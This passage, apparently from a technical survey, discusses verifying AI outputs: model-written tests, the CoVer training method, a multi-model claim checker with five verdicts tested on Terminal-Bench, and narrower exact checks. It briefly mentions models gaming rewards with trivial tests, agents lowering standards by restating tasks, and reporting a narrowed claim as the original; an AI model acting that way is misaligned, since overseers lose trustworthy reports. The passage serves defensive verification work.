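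Sometimes the model produces no usable tests, often because it reaches its output limit before finishing them. For three versions of a 27-billion-parameter model, asking for one test per line instead of a single structured list raised the share of LiveCodeBench tasks with usable tests from about 1–2% to 51–98%, because completed tests were no longer lost when the output was cut off.

A model can also learn to write better tests, but rewarding it when programs pass its tests encourages trivial tests that every program passes, as Nunez and Najafirad (2026) point out in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*. Their method, CoVer, trains one model to write both programs and tests. It runs each new test on 16 programs and rewards the test if its results help predict how well those programs do on trusted tests. It gives no reward if weaker programs are more likely to pass than stronger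 ones.

Without selection, CoVer's 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 35.9% of the problems across five benchmarks, compared with 30.2% for the original model. When model-written tests were used to choose among eight programs, the trained model solved 42.5% and the original 39.0%. Selection therefore added 6.6 points for the trained model and 8.8 for the original. The training improved the programs, but these results don't show that it made the tests better for choosing among them.

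Model-written tests are useful as a second score, but passing them is not an exact verdict on the task. A cascade should therefore record "passed model-written tests" as a separate reason for acceptance.

### Exact checks of parts of a claim

If a checker can't settle a whole claim, it may still settle parts of the claim. Sun and colleagues built a system that does this for agents working on a computer, whose tasks might require a file with certain contents or a program that meets a speed target.

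One language model turns the agent's work into a list of claims and records which claims depend on others. Another lists the requirements for the final result from the task description alone, so the agent can't lower the standard by describing an easier task. A third looks for missing or excessive requirements. Other models then propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the evidence. An ordinary program, not a language model, combines the results into one of five verdicts:

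| Verdict | Meaning for the final result |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every requirement held, with conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every requirement held, but some evidence was limited |
| Partial | Every check that ran was successful, but at least one could not run |
| Unverified | A check did not finish, or the only evidence was the agent's own record |
| Refuted | A conclusive check found that the result breaks a requirement |

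These verdicts are a good model for a cascade's records because a reviewer who receives a "partial" case with a list of the missing checks can start with those. The system also keeps the agent's reasoning separate from its result. A claim in the middle of an argument is only as reliable as the weakest claim it depends on, so proving nine of ten steps does not establish the conclusion. But a faulty step does not refute a final result that passes its own checks.

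The team tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using five recorded attempts at each of 89 tasks. The choice between attempts mattered on the 36 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, and the system chose correctly on 30 of these. A method that scores the agent's written record chose correctly on 24 with the same underlying model and on about 28 in its best published version. The comparison may favour the new system, because a task counted as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place succeeded, and ties are more likely with only five verdicts and a simple tie-breaking rule than with detailed numerical scores.

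The six failures had three causes. On two tasks, the system verified a wrong result because it relied on data the agent had produced. On two others, it refuted the only successful attempt because it interpreted a requirement too literally. On the last two, the decisive checks could not run, so every attempt was unverified.

When Sun and colleagues repeated some cases with a stronger model, it corrected some of these mistakes but not others. In one case, the first model had marked a correct result as refuted because no output showed the version number of a required library. The stronger model did not treat the missing output as proof that the version was wrong. In another case, the stronger model gave a wrong result the verdict "partial" instead of "verified".

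Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the system while working on tasks. The agent completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the system and 63 without it, and solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems with it and 8 without it. Each version attempted each task only once. The agent with the system also took about ten times as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. Checking a recorded attempt took tens of minutes, compared with about three minutes to produce one. That much time is hard to justify for every output but may be reasonable for the few that a cascade can't settle any other way.

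### Checking a narrower claim

Another option is to replace the claim with one the exact checker can settle. *JURY-RL* includes a problem that asks for the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. A full proof that the answer is 1,152 has to show that no choice of x and y gives a larger value, which requires an inequality argument. Checking that x = 8 and y = 6 give 1,152 is much easier. This check proves that the maximum is at least 1,152 and refutes any smaller answer, but it does not rule out a larger one.

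A similar check often works for a program without tests. A correct answer to the second-largest-number task must appear in the list, and exactly one distinct number in the list must be larger. A short script can check this without knowing the expected output. The script can try all 3,880 lists of two to five numbers from 0 to 4 that contain at least two distinct numbers. The faulty program fails on the list 1, 1, 0 because it returns 1, and no number in the list is larger. A program that passes is correct on those lists but may fail on longer lists or negative numbers.

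The cascade has to report the narrower claim along with the verdict. "The maximum is at least 1,152" and "correct on all 3,880 short lists" are exact results, and a user can decide whether they are enough. If the cascade records only "verified", it presents a verdict on the narrower claim as a verdict on the original, as a translator does when it changes a theorem until Lean can prove it.
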